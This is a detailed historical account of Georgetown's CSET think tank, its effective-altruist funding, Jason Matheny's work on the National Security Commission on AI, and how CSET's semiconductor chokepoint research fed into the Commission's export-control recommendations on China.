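# CSET staff in the National Security Commission on AI and the Biden administration

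## CSET, the AI Commission and the White House offices involved

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C., that studies how new technologies, especially artificial intelligence, affect national and international security. Georgetown launched it in early 2019 with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement. Its first director, Jason Matheny, was already a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (the Commission), a temporary body that Congress had created in 2018. Matheny moved to the White House in 2021. Others from CSET also took posts in the Biden administration, which later restricted chip exports to China and issued orders on AI safety. Critics and former officials disagree about how much these people shaped those policies.

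### CSET's purpose and first team

Before coming to Georgetown, Matheny directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the U.S. spy agencies. Georgetown University's launch announcement, *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, promised nonpartisan analysis for policymakers and academics. In *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, a Georgetown University interview for the launch, he said CSET would spend its first two years on AI because it would have broad effects on security and because policymakers wanted more analysis of it than the think tanks could supply. He also wanted CSET to give his former government colleagues more data than he had when making high-stakes decisions about new technologies.

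Matheny described three streams of work. The first would compare countries' scientific and industrial strength in AI by measuring investment, publications, data and hardware. The second would track talent and knowledge, including how trade and workforce policy might serve a global competition and how to protect research from theft. The third would study AI's effect on other strategic technologies, such as cyber operations, and how rival states could avoid accidents and miscalculation. Most of this work concerns relative national strength, and only half of the third stream concerns accidents. Matheny also did not emphasize catastrophe, saying that the AI systems of the day were brittle, easy to fool and more likely to produce "digital Flubber" than Skynet.

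The founding staff suited that program. William Hannas had been the CIA's main open-source analyst of Chinese science and technology. Helen Toner had advised on AI policy at Open Philanthropy and then studied the Chinese AI scene from Beijing. Dewey Murdick, who later succeeded Matheny as director, ran data science. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown scholar of cybersecurity and statecraft, joined as a faculty fellow.

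CSET's stated goals also included preparing staff, students and affiliates for "key roles within the policy community", and Matheny spoke of helping to train a generation of policymakers. When CSET staff later went into government, this fit an aim that the center and its funder had announced publicly at the start.

### Effective altruism and the Open Philanthropy grants

Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of Open Philanthropy's money. The foundation, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, recommended $55 million over five years to launch CSET in January 2019. It filed the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", a choice that makes little sense without some knowledge of effective altruism.

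Effective altruism is a philosophical and social movement whose followers try to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, counting everyone's interests equally. Some of its best-known causes are charities for the global poor, but many in the movement also hold that people not yet born matter as much as people now alive. On that view, a disaster that ended humanity would be far worse than the deaths it caused at the time, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing, and even a small cut in its likelihood could be worth a great deal. This reasoning led many effective altruists to AI, which they feared might contribute to large-scale harm through accidents, loss of human control, or misuse such as making biological weapons. Matheny was familiar with this reasoning from his work on existential risks at Oxford's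 Future of Humanity Institute, which is noted in a biography among the Commission's papers. The privacy group EPIC obtained the papers under the Freedom of Information Act, and they appear as NSCAI's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

In its public grant notice, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy argued that AI research is among the few fields that might change the world, for good on balance but with real risks. The foundation reasoned that if progress stayed fast, governments would face more and more calls to act. Their funding decisions and regulations could do much good or much harm, depending on details nobody could foresee in 2019. So the foundation thought it worth paying early for advisers who understood the technology and whom officials would trust.

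Open Philanthropy also thought that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority. It took the point from a report by the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig. *Technology Roulette* argued that superiority is not the same as security, because being ahead does nothing to prevent accidents or "emergent effects". Danzig used this term for outcomes produced by a system as a whole rather than by any single part, and his example was the First World War. Open Philanthropy placed some of the most important AI risks in these two categories, including arms races, and warned that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make them much worse.

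Open Philanthropy thus had published doubts about treating America's lead over China as the goal, yet it funded a center that would soon measure that lead. The two positions can be reconciled, since officials who think in terms of competition will listen to people who can tell them who is ahead, and Open Philanthropy put great weight on Matheny's standing in defense and intelligence circles. This account of the foundation's strategy is an inference, because the notice did not spell it out.

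It did spell out its reservations. Advice might be premature while the risks of advanced AI remained speculative. CSET might draw attention to AI and bring on regulation too early, which the foundation feared could be harmful. And so much rested on Matheny that his departure would force it to reconsider its support. He did depart, in March 2021, and five months later Open Philanthropy committed a further $38.92 million over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. (Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation.)

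In *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), the Washington Examiner put Open Philanthropy's giving to CSET between 2019 and 2021 at $97 million. The individual grants total $101.92 million: $55 million in January 2019, $8 million in January 2021 (also listed by Good Ventures) and $38.92 million in August 2021. The lower figure may be the first grant plus the $42 million increase that CSET announced when it put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. The Hoya's *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025* gives the same two numbers and names the smaller donors, the Hewlett Foundation and the Public Interest Technology University Network. On any of these counts, Open Philanthropy provided nearly all of CSET's funding.

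### The Commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in section 1051 of the *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018), the yearly law that authorizes military spending. The act took effect on August 13, 2018, and made the Commission an independent body within the executive branch. The Commission was to review advances in AI and related technologies and consider how the United States could advance AI to meet its security and defense needs.

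Congress listed ten subjects for the Commission. The first five are American competitiveness, keeping a technological advantage, foreign investment and cooperation, research funding, and the recruitment of talent. The next four are the risks of military AI, including the laws of war and the danger of escalation; ethics; data standards; and the future evolution of AI, with "appropriate mechanisms for managing such technology". The tenth is anything else the Commission thought relevant to the common defense. The list has no separate entry for loss of control over advanced AI, so a commissioner who wanted to discuss it had to raise it under the risks of military use, the future evolution of the technology or the catch-all.

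Congress let the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on each of six committees fill 12 of the Commission's 15 seats. The Commission (NSCAI) published most of the nominators' names with its list of members, and the trade publication Inside Defense reported the appointments in early 2019.

| Committee | Republican's choice | Democrat's choice |
|---|---|---|
| House Armed Services | Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google | Eric Horvitz, Microsoft |
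| Senate Armed Services | Katharina McFarland, former Pentagon acquisition official | Robert Work, former deputy defense secretary |
| House Intelligence | Safra Catz, Oracle | Steve Chien, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory |
| Senate Intelligence | Jason Matheny, former director of IARPA | Chris Darby, In-Q-Tel |
| House Energy and Commerce | Andy Jassy, Amazon Web Services | Mignon Clyburn, former telecommunications regulator |
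| Senate Commerce | José-Marie Griffiths, Dakota State University | Ken Ford, Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition |

The Defense Department also appointed William Mark of the research institute SRI International and Andrew Moore of Google Cloud. The Commerce Department chose Gilman Louie, a venture capitalist who had founded In-Q-Tel, the CIA-backed investment fund. Schmidt became chair and Work vice chair. Senator Richard Burr had picked Matheny by the statutory deadline of November 13, 2018, before CSET existed. After CSET was founded, its director held one of the 15 seats, and serving executives of Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google held four.

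The Commission was a federal advisory committee and could only make recommendations. Its *Final Report* addressed proposals to the president and Congress, and attached draft statutes and executive orders so that they could act quickly. By then Congress had already written a number of the Commission's earlier recommendations into the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021. EPIC complained in *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards* (2021) that the commissioners had proposed safeguards for government AI but no substantive limits on its use for Congress to enact.

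Because the AI Commission was an advisory body, its work is well documented. The commissioners held five public plenary sessions, posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment and released over 2,500 pages in response to information requests.

The final report was originally due in October 2020, a few weeks before the presidential election. The commissioners submitted it on March 1, 2021, after a unanimous vote, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). President Biden therefore received it forty days into his term, when he still had posts to fill. The Commission closed on October 1, 2021.

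### The NSC staff, OSTP and BIS

The National Security Council (NSC) formally consists of the president, the vice president and senior cabinet members. A White House staff under the national security adviser does its day-to-day work. The staff convenes departments, drafts decision papers and memoranda for the president, presses agencies to settle disputes and checks that they carry out the president's decisions, but it cannot issue regulations.

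The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress established in 1976, advises the president on science and coordinates research across federal agencies. It produces strategies, reports and guidance but has no general power to regulate companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, does have such a power. It writes the Export Administration Regulations, which determine what goods, software and technical knowledge need a license before they go to a given country or buyer. It decides on license applications together with other departments and investigates violations. A company that breaks the rules risks fines, and its managers can go to prison. By coincidence, the permanent legal basis for these controls, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, is part of the same defense authorization act that created the Commission.

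The president can bind federal agencies by executive order, but can bind private firms only where a statute gives him the power. A typical example of the White House offices' role is an order that President Trump signed in January 2025, which CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* reproduces in part. Trump told his science adviser, his national security adviser and his special adviser for AI and crypto to write an action plan and to review everything that agencies had done under a Biden order on AI that he had revoked.

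It is hard to assign credit for export controls. An NSC official can propose a control, write the options paper and run the meetings where the departments agree to it, but the published rule will carry only the name of BIS.

### Who counts as CSET-linked

In the strict sense, "CSET-linked" covers people whom CSET employed and people who held a formal affiliation there, such as a fellowship, before or during their government service. It excludes people who only cited CSET's research, attended a briefing or served with Matheny on the Commission. A looser definition could cover many of the people who worked on AI policy in Washington after 2019.

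CSET made similar distinctions when it announced its enlarged grant. It listed former staff who had gone to the NSC, OSTP and Congress, then current staff on fellowships in government, and, separately, the bodies that had cited its work. The last list includes the White House, the Commission and the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank that is not part of CSET.

An affiliation with CSET can involve little work there, so the type of affiliation matters. James Baker was a distinguished fellow at CSET while he directed an institute at Syracuse University. Buchanan taught at Georgetown while he was a CSET fellow, and he was running the center's CyberAI project by the time he went to the White House.

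Sharing a funder with CSET is not a link to CSET, though the two are easily confused. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to federal agencies about CSET and other organizations, complaining that AI fellows in government might be shaping policy to suit whoever funded their home organizations. Even a direct link to CSET is weak evidence of influence. The Washington Examiner acknowledged, in an article otherwise critical of the arrangement, that ties to CSET do not mean the center or its donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often back people who already agree with them.

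### Timeline, 2018 to January 2025

- August 13, 2018: The defense authorization act creating the Commission becomes law.
- November 13, 2018: The deadline for appointing commissioners passes, with Matheny among those chosen.
- January 2019: Open Philanthropy awards $55 million to launch CSET.
- February 28, 2019: Georgetown announces the new center, a date Muehlhauser (2019) gives in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*.
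- March 2019: The Commission begins work.
- November 4, 2019: The Commission sends Congress an interim report.
- January 20, 2021: Joe Biden takes office.
- March 1, 2021: The Commission submits its final report.
- March 2021: Matheny joins the White House.
- August 2021: Open Philanthropy awards CSET a further $38.92 million.
- October 1, 2021: The Commission closes.
- June 2022: Matheny leaves the White House.
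- October 7, 2022: BIS announces controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- October 24, 2024: Biden signs a national security memorandum on AI.
- January 20, 2025: Donald Trump takes office and revokes Executive Order 14110.

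## Jason Matheny on the Commission, and what it said about AI risk

### The appointment

Matheny probably owed his seat on the Commission to his work in the intelligence agencies. Senator Richard Burr of North Carolina, who nominated him, chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees those agencies. NSCAI recorded the nomination without giving Burr's reasons, but Matheny was well qualified. According to CSET's *Jason Matheny*, a staff biography, he had helped to lead the federal plan for AI research that the White House released in 2016. He had also sat on the White House Select Committee on AI, created in 2018.

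Matheny seems to have been chosen for the Commission before he started CSET. Inside Defense, working from congressional records, listed Burr's choice among those made by the November 2018 deadline. The Commission's draft biographies of December 17, released in NSCAI (2020), describe Matheny as the former head of IARPA and do not mention CSET. Alone, the biographies would be weak evidence, because a redaction index from NSCAI (2020) suggests that the draft also covered two people who were never appointed.

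*Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security* (SD Québec, 2019) reports that the Commission's full membership became public on January 18, 2019. Georgetown announced CSET about six weeks later. By March 12, the Commission was calling Matheny CSET's founding director in a press release that EPIC (2020) later filed in court.

Burr chose Matheny, then a former intelligence official, before Open Philanthropy funded CSET, so the think tank could not have got him onto the Commission. Matheny may already have been discussing a new center with the foundation that November, since a grant of that size takes time to prepare, but there is no sign that this affected Burr's choice. CSET gained its link to the Commission when Matheny became its director. He could see which questions the commissioners were taking up, and CSET could research them.

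### The EPIC lawsuit

Much of what outsiders know about Matheny's work as a commissioner comes from a lawsuit by EPIC. The Commission met in private for its first sixteen months. EPIC counts five full meetings between March 2019 and January 2020 that the Commission did not announce in the Federal Register or open to the public. EPIC also says, in its running account of the case, that the Commission held more than 200 closed meetings with technology firms, defense contractors and others before its interim report. EPIC asked the Defense Department for the Commission's papers in February 2019, asked the Commission itself in September, and sued both on September 27.

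The case involved two laws. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records that a federal agency already holds. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires committees that advise the government to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers while they work. The government's lawyers first argued that the Commission was not an agency and so did not have to release its records. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected that argument on December 3, 2019, in an opinion that Justia reproduces, and the court later ordered the Commission to process 800 pages a month.

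The lawyers then argued that one body could not be subject to both laws. McFadden disagreed again on June 1, 2020, writing that Congress had imposed "Janus-like transparency obligations", a reference, Law & Crime explained, to the Roman god who looked into both the past and the future. The Commission held its first public meeting on July 20. The case ended a year later with a settlement over EPIC's legal fees, as EPIC (2021) announced.

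The papers that EPIC won show who attended and chaired the private meetings, what each group was supposed to study and which organizations briefed it, but they seldom show what anybody argued. The government may withhold opinions and advice that officials exchange before a decision, and the Commission used this exemption heavily. It blacked out the main points that Matheny's group took from its briefings. In an index entry about another group's notes, NSCAI (2020) explained that such passages held staff members' impressions and proposed next steps, written before the Commission had decided anything.

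EPIC's list of the releases includes emails from Safra Catz, Eric Horvitz, Andy Jassy, Andrew Moore and Eric Schmidt, all of whom worked for or had led large technology companies, but none from Matheny. He may still have pressed his colleagues to adopt particular recommendations, but historians lack the kind of document that could show it.

### Matheny's working group

The Commission did its early work in small groups. Its staff first proposed five. According to their planning slides, the fifth, on international competitiveness, was to cover export controls, immigration, treaties, arms control, international bodies and "potential carrots and sticks". By May 2019 this group was called the Working Group on Ensuring International Cooperation and Competitiveness in AI, and Matheny was chairing it.

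Chris Darby and Gilman Louie were the only other commissioners who attended its meetings in May and June. Darby ran In-Q-Tel, the CIA-backed fund that Louie had founded. All three members came from the part of government and business that finds new technology for the intelligence agencies.

The group had two objectives, according to the summary of its May 7 meeting (NSCAI 2020). It was to find non-military steps that would keep the United States from ceding an advantage in AI to its adversaries, and to look for common interests on which Washington could lead international cooperation. The May meeting focused on the first objective. Its stated purpose was to understand how China pursued its AI goals through diplomacy, economic pressure and espionage. The briefers came from the NSC, the intelligence agencies and the FBI, among others.

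The June 20 meeting was about cooperation, mostly with friendly governments. According to another set of papers from NSCAI (2020), the State Department described the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, and diplomats from Japan, Britain, Australia and the European Union then presented their AI strategies. Neither agenda has an item on accidents or on losing control of advanced systems. The closest item is a standing topic called "Entanglement vs competition with adversaries", which could have covered dangers shared by the United States and China, or only trade and research ties.

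As chair, Matheny probably had much influence over what his colleagues heard. A planning paper for the AI workforce group gave its chair, José-Marie Griffiths, the right to approve every expert in advance. If the same rule applied in Matheny's group, he could decide which briefers to invite. He did not have the same control over the text. At the June meeting, the three commissioners agreed that staff would write a memo of the group's findings for review in September. The memo would then go into the interim report, which all the commissioners would discuss in October before its completion in November.

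NSCAI (2020) lists a 46-page "WG4 Research Memo" on international cooperation from September 2019, which the Commission withheld in full. The memo is almost certainly from Matheny's group, which seems to have become Working Group 4 when the Commission cut its working groups from five to four. It would be the best guide to what the group concluded.

Matheny also worked outside his own group, joining Catz's group on military and intelligence uses of AI for the afternoon of April 26, 2019. A staff status report from NSCAI (2020) names him just before an invitation for "other commissioners" to attend meetings of the Commission's special project on responsible and ethical AI, which suggests that he had already joined it. The project's staff had been looking into AI principles, bias and reviews of autonomous weapons. The released papers contain no stronger evidence that he took part in discussions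 of AI risk.

The agenda for a meeting of Mignon Clyburn's group on public-private partnerships lists a speaker from the Centre for Effective Altruism, but the Commission removed the person's name. The group met in Santa Clara, California, on May 7, while Matheny was chairing his own group's meeting. The speaker was listed for a session on cooperation with the Pentagon, along with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist known for his warnings about uncontrollable AI and his campaign against autonomous weapons, and Trae Stephens of the defense company Anduril.

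The questions set for the session were how the Pentagon could work with companies and nonprofits to improve citizens' well-being and what hindered cooperation. Russell or the speaker from the Centre may still have raised catastrophic risk. Nothing in the papers indicates that Matheny was involved in the invitations.

### Staff, outside contributors and votes

The Commission's staff did most of its writing. NSCAI's *Staff List* names 29 people in research and analysis alone, under the executive director, Yll Bajraktari. It also acknowledges about 60 outside contributors, without giving their employers or the chapters they worked on.

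At least two of the 60 were at CSET while the Commission was sitting. Andrew Imbrie was a senior fellow there and led a study of AI alliances that CSET published in February 2020. John Bansemer, a retired Air Force general, co-wrote CSET's study of automated cyberattacks later that year. Imbrie may have helped with the recommendations on allies, because his subject was close to that of Matheny's group, but this can't be confirmed from the list alone. CSET was one of many places where the Commission looked for help. The list also includes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two prominent writers on autonomous weapons who worked elsewhere.

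In March 2020 NSCAI announced that it would issue recommendations each quarter, as it became confident of them, rather than save everything for the final report. Budgets and defense bills for the year were already under way. It also published advice in response to events. In May 2020, for example, it proposed privacy safeguards for COVID-19 contact-tracing apps. NSCAI (2020) summarized the second quarterly set of recommendations in a July memo. They included a reserve corps of technologists and a "discriminate use" of export controls.

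This schedule gave a commissioner with a ready proposal several chances to get it adopted, but each proposal needed the support of the whole commission. The commissioners approved the quarter's recommendations unanimously at the July 20 meeting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020). Defense Daily's *AI Commission Adopts Recommendations To Strengthen Roles Of DoD, Intelligence CTOs* reported that they approved dozens more at a later session. The final vote in March 2021 was also unanimous.

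The commissioners' unanimity makes it harder to tell who deserves credit for what, since a recommendation that passed 15 to 0 may have had a single determined sponsor or fifteen mild supporters. Matheny agreed to the whole *Final Report*, including the parts that a person worried about AI catastrophe might have wanted to change. So did Catz and Jassy, whose companies sold cloud computing to the government.

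### What Matheny said in public

Matheny explained the Commission's proposals in at least three interviews in 2020 on *Eye on A.I.*, a podcast by the journalist Craig S. Smith. In May, he discussed his group's advice that the government name a senior national security official as its contact point for AI (Eye on A.I., 2020). The group also wanted several allied countries to form a working group to cooperate on AI and make their systems work together. He also spoke about the need for AI war games, according to CSET's *AI War Games and the Challenge of China*, an article adapted from an episode of the podcast.

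Matheny's August 19 interview is the one most often relevant to AI safety, because CSET's *Eye on AI* (2020), a notice posted five days later, gave its subjects as "export controls and AI safety". The podcast's own summary, Eye on A.I. (2020), instead listed export controls for sensitive technology and the difficulty of protecting digital assets such as algorithms and data, which is a matter of theft and espionage. Matheny may well have talked about safety too, but the summary suggests it was a lesser part of the conversation. The notice does not prove that he used the Commission to campaign on catastrophic risk.

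In October he returned to talk about coordinating AI work with NATO and making India the center of an American AI strategy in Asia. The strategy's aim was "to counter China" (Eye on A.I., 2020).

These interviews were part of the Commission's publicity. A catalogue of its podcast, *National Security Commission on AI*, lists episodes with Matheny on the same dates in May and August, and the Commission thanked a Craig Smith among its outside contributors, so Matheny was speaking for his colleagues as well as for himself. Although he was the commissioner with a background in existential risk, he publicly represented the Commission on competition with China, discussing cooperation with allies and the protection of American technology. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft executive, represented its work on safety and did both episodes on ethical and responsible AI.

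### AI risk in the final report

In NSCAI's January 2021 draft of the report, the first eight chapters are about defending the country and using AI responsibly to do it. The other eight are titled "Winning the Technology Competition". Most of what the commissioners wrote about danger is in the first half, and none of the sixteen chapters is about loss of control over advanced AI.

The commissioners gave one chapter of their report to "justified confidence", meaning trust based on evidence of how an AI system performs. They wanted more federal research on making systems reliable and resistant to attack, better testing at the Pentagon, and common performance measures from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They also wanted each national security department to have a senior official responsible for these matters.

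The commissioners argued mainly that if AI systems failed in unpredictable and harmful ways, commanders would refuse to use them, Congress would stop funding them and the public would turn against them. On this reasoning, the United States needs safe AI to have military AI at all, so safety contributes to military advantage. The argument works well for a targeting system that misidentifies trucks, but less well for a system that passes every test and fails only once it is powerful, because such a system would earn the confidence the commissioners wanted to see. Matheny had called AI systems brittle and easy to fool when CSET began, but most specialists would have agreed by 2019, so the remark is weak evidence that he influenced this chapter. Horvitz's connection to it is better documented.

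Other safeguards concerned Americans' rights. According to EPIC, the commissioners asked for risk assessments of federal AI systems, an independent auditor and a larger role for the government's privacy and civil liberties board. These measures addressed surveillance and unfair treatment, and the commissioners did not present them as protection from catastrophe.

The commissioners recognized that autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, could turn a small clash into an unwanted war by malfunctioning or by interacting with an enemy's machines in untested ways. They still refused to support a global ban, because they doubted that governments could agree on a definition or verify compliance, and they expected Russia and China to break their word. They also held that a properly tested weapon could comply with the laws of war if a human commander authorized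 its use, and they considered the Pentagon's existing procedures good enough to ensure this.

Instead of a ban, the commissioners proposed that the United States work out standards with its allies and fund research on how to verify future agreements and stop the weapons from spreading. EPIC called the refusal to back a ban controversial. Critics could fairly object that a ban might still slow the spread of the weapons even if it were hard to verify, as some arms treaties have done. The commissioners doubted that rivals would keep a ban, and argued that one only Americans kept would weaken the country without making anyone safer. They acknowledged the danger but would not give up American advantage to reduce it. Matheny voted for the report, but no released document records anything more about his views.

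The nuclear recommendations come closest to treating AI as a danger to everyone. The commissioners urged the United States to affirm publicly that only human beings may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. This was already American policy, so the pledge would cost Washington nothing, and its value lay in whatever the other two would promise. (Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on a statement of this kind in November 2024.)

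The commissioners also wanted to talk with Russia and China about crisis stability, which means keeping a confrontation from giving either side a reason to strike first. They suggested adding AI to the existing security talks with Russia and starting comparable talks with China. If machines shorten the time leaders have to judge a warning, both sides are at greater risk, even if one has a technological lead. Richard Danzig made this point about superiority and security, and it was one of Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding CSET.

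The resemblance may be due to Matheny, but Robert Work, the vice chairman and a former deputy defense secretary, was at least as likely to have sponsored a proposal about nuclear weapons. Matheny ran the group on international cooperation, whose subjects had originally included treaties and arms control, and he had announced that CSET would study how rivals could avoid accidents and miscalculation. But by May 2019 his group's objective covered only non-military steps, which seems to exclude nuclear command. Congress had itself told the Commission to study escalation, so the topic need not have come from him.

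The commissioners' advice on biology gives more equal weight to AI's dangers and competition with China. They warned that AI could help someone engineer a more lethal pathogen, and they called for a new national biodefense strategy that took such threats into account. They also treated biotechnology as another field where the United States had to compete with China, and they worried about Chinese companies gathering genetic data on Americans. Matheny knew the subject from working at the Center for Biosecurity before he joined IARPA. But the commissioners were finishing their report during a pandemic and would probably have written about disease without his prompting.

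The commissioners gave much less space to general AI, meaning systems with abilities as broad as a person's. In a short passage, they anticipated more general capabilities and allowed that progress might come in leaps. They thought such leaps could bring new risks, and advised the government to watch for them and to invest in keeping AI systems in line with human goals and values. Researchers who fear losing control of AI share this concern, though the commissioners put it mildly and didn't mention extinction. Their advice gave agencies little to act on, since they named no threshold at which agencies should do more than watch.

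Matheny is the obvious candidate for the source of this passage, given his years at the Future of Humanity Institute, but Horvitz is nearly as likely. His biography in the Commission's papers credits him with founding a hundred-year study of AI and with work on its ethics, law and safety. Congress had also asked the Commission for advice on how AI would evolve and how to manage it, so someone on the staff would have had to write a few sentences on the subject even if neither man had been a member.

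## CSET's China research in the Commission's report

The commissioners gave only general advice about advanced AI but specific advice about computer chips. In Chapter 14 of the *Final Report*, on protecting American technology, they named chipmaking machines that the United States and two of its allies should stop selling to China. Much of the technical detail matches work by CSET researchers, who had argued since the spring of 2020 that China's dependence on foreign chips gave democracies an advantage worth keeping.

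### The argument for keeping China dependent

Ben Buchanan of CSET wrote in August 2020 that machine learning depends on algorithms, data and computing power, or compute. Algorithms and data are easy to copy, but computing power requires manufactured chips. Engineers name each generation of chips in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer generations, and the best chips in 2020 were at 5 nanometers. Saif Khan, a CSET research fellow with a background in physics and intellectual property law, estimated in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021) that the same work would cost five times as much on chips older than the 16-nanometer generation as on 5-nanometer chips. A country with older chips could still train AI systems, but it would have to spend much more.

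China could not make the newest chips. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), Khan and his CSET colleague Carrick Flynn put Chinese companies' share of the world's chipmaking capacity at 15.2 percent, but at only 3 percent when they gave more weight to advanced chips. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, had begun to make a small number of 14-nanometer chips, about five years behind TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea. SMIC received subsidies worth more than 40 percent of its revenue, compared with about 1 to 3 percent for TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

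China was weaker still in chipmaking equipment. It produced about 2 percent of the world's supply, while companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan had more than 90 percent of the market. Photolithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon, had the fewest suppliers. Only ASML of the Netherlands and Nikon of Japan sold photolithography machines that could make chips at 90 nanometers or below in large numbers, and only ASML made the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed to mass-produce the most advanced chips. Khan called inputs like these chokepoints because China needed them and, for the time being, could get them only from the United States and its allies.

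Khan and Flynn concluded that if the three countries withheld the machines, China would have to keep buying its best chips from democracies, which could then decide who in China received them. They wanted democracies to refuse sales to the Chinese military and surveillance agencies but keep selling chips for peaceful commercial use. A general ban on chips would push ordinary Chinese companies to buy from Chinese factories, helping the industry the controls were meant to hold back.

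They were very pessimistic about China's chances of making its own chipmaking equipment, but they thought controls were still needed because China could catch up in making chips if foreigners sold it the machines. Its share of world chipmaking capacity had risen from 8 percent in 2007 to about 15 percent, and it could narrow the remaining gap if progress at the leading edge slowed. They calculated that with controls, China would gradually lose its 45-nanometer and newer factories as the machines wore out, and its quality-adjusted share would fall from 3 percent to 0.2 percent.

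The argument is least convincing on the cost to equipment makers. Khan and Flynn expected them to lose little in the long run, because world demand for chips would stay the same and factories elsewhere would need the same machines. But they also reported that China bought more American equipment than Taiwan did despite having less capacity, which they thought heavy subsidies might explain. Factories in other countries would not necessarily buy as much.

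The argument also depended on cooperation with allies. Tarun Chhabra, who like Buchanan later worked in the White House, helped write CSET's February 2020 study of AI alliances. Khan's papers applied the same idea to chips, since no single country controlled all the important machines.

*U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan 2020) described a chokepoint that had already worked, against Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory chip maker that allegedly stole trade secrets from the American company Micron. Jinhua had just built a $6 billion factory and was still installing its machines when the Commerce Department cut off American exports to it in 2018. Staff from the equipment maker Applied Materials left the same day. Engineers from two other American companies and from ASML soon followed, and Jinhua halted operations in 2019. Khan thought ASML might have left because its machines were of little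 use without the American ones. The case is good evidence that foreign suppliers could stop a new factory from opening, but weaker evidence that they could stop an established company like SMIC, which could run for years on equipment it already owned.

### Khan's options for export controls

By January 2021 Khan had turned the argument into a set of options. He wanted governments to restrict equipment and materials for Chinese chip factories first. If that proved politically impossible or failed, they could restrict the software and licensed designs that Chinese chip designers used. He also compared four possible cutoffs between old technology that China could buy and new technology that it could not.

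| Controls cover equipment for chips at | Cost of chips outside the controls, compared with 5 nm | Chinese equipment market affected, 2021 projection | Khan's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | 25 times | $9.6 billion | Moderately effective in the near term |
| 28 nm and below | 13 times | $7.5 billion | Highly effective in at least the near term |
| 16 nm and below | 5 times | $1.1 billion | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
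| 5 nm and below | Less than 2 times | $0 | Highly effective in the long term, but perhaps too narrow |

Khan called the 45-nanometer cutoff the boldest option but expected a cutoff at 28 or 16 nanometers to stay effective longer. SMIC already had plenty of older equipment, so a wide ban would cost foreign suppliers a lot and at first do little to reduce China's supply of 45-nanometer chips.

Khan also wanted presumptive denial, a licensing policy under which officials refuse an application unless they have a special reason to grant it. The United States already required licenses for some chipmaking equipment, but officials considered each application separately and usually approved it. Khan found that American exports of such equipment to China more than doubled between 2014 and 2019, especially because the rules had come to cover fewer machines. But requiring licenses for more machines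 would achieve little if officials kept approving the sales.

The United States could not stop sales of advanced photolithography machines on its own, because American companies made neither EUV machines nor the older argon fluoride (ArF) immersion machines, the only other type able to mass-produce chips at 28 nanometers or below. The Dutch and Japanese governments would have to stop the sales, and Khan acknowledged that the Dutch might refuse. In that case, he suggested that the United States and Japan restrict other essential tools. He also thought the Dutch and Japanese would be more willing to cooperate if Washington restricted American products too, so that it had "skin in the game".

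He opposed broad controls by the United States alone because Chinese customers would turn to foreign suppliers and the American industry would decline. He warned that slow licensing could do nearly as much damage as a ban, because customers who feared a refusal would look elsewhere.

The plan's success depended on how quickly China could replace the equipment it could no longer buy. Khan noted that a Shanghai company, SMEE, planned to introduce a 28-nanometer immersion machine soon, but he expected it to run at less than a third of the speed of the leading models. CSET estimated that China would need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV machines and might never succeed. Khan acknowledged that China could progress faster than expected, because Beijing could spend billions of dollars a year on photolithography if that was all it lacked. This was one of his reasons for considering controls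 on several kinds of equipment at once. CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* also describes building domestic machines as a priority for the Chinese government, though a hard one to achieve.

Khan supported the controls mostly for reasons of security and human rights. He most wanted to restrict uses such as military AI, nuclear weapons design and surveillance. He mentioned arms races as one danger of an independent Chinese chip industry, and hoped that democracies could ensure AI was developed safely and ethically if they controlled advanced chips. These views partly overlap with Open Philanthropy's worries about racing and accidents, but Khan did not mention the loss of human control over AI when he set out his policy aims.

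### Khan's paper in the Commission's endnotes

The commissioners followed the chapters of their report with a *Blueprint for Action*, which listed steps for each department. In the blueprint for Chapter 14, they asked the State and Commerce Departments to align American, Dutch and Japanese export policy on high-end chipmaking equipment. All three countries would presumptively deny licenses to export this equipment to China, particularly EUV and ArF immersion machines. A Commission official connected the proposal to China's promotion of authoritarianism abroad and said, "It boils down to semiconductors," according to *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, a Reuters story in The Financial Express.

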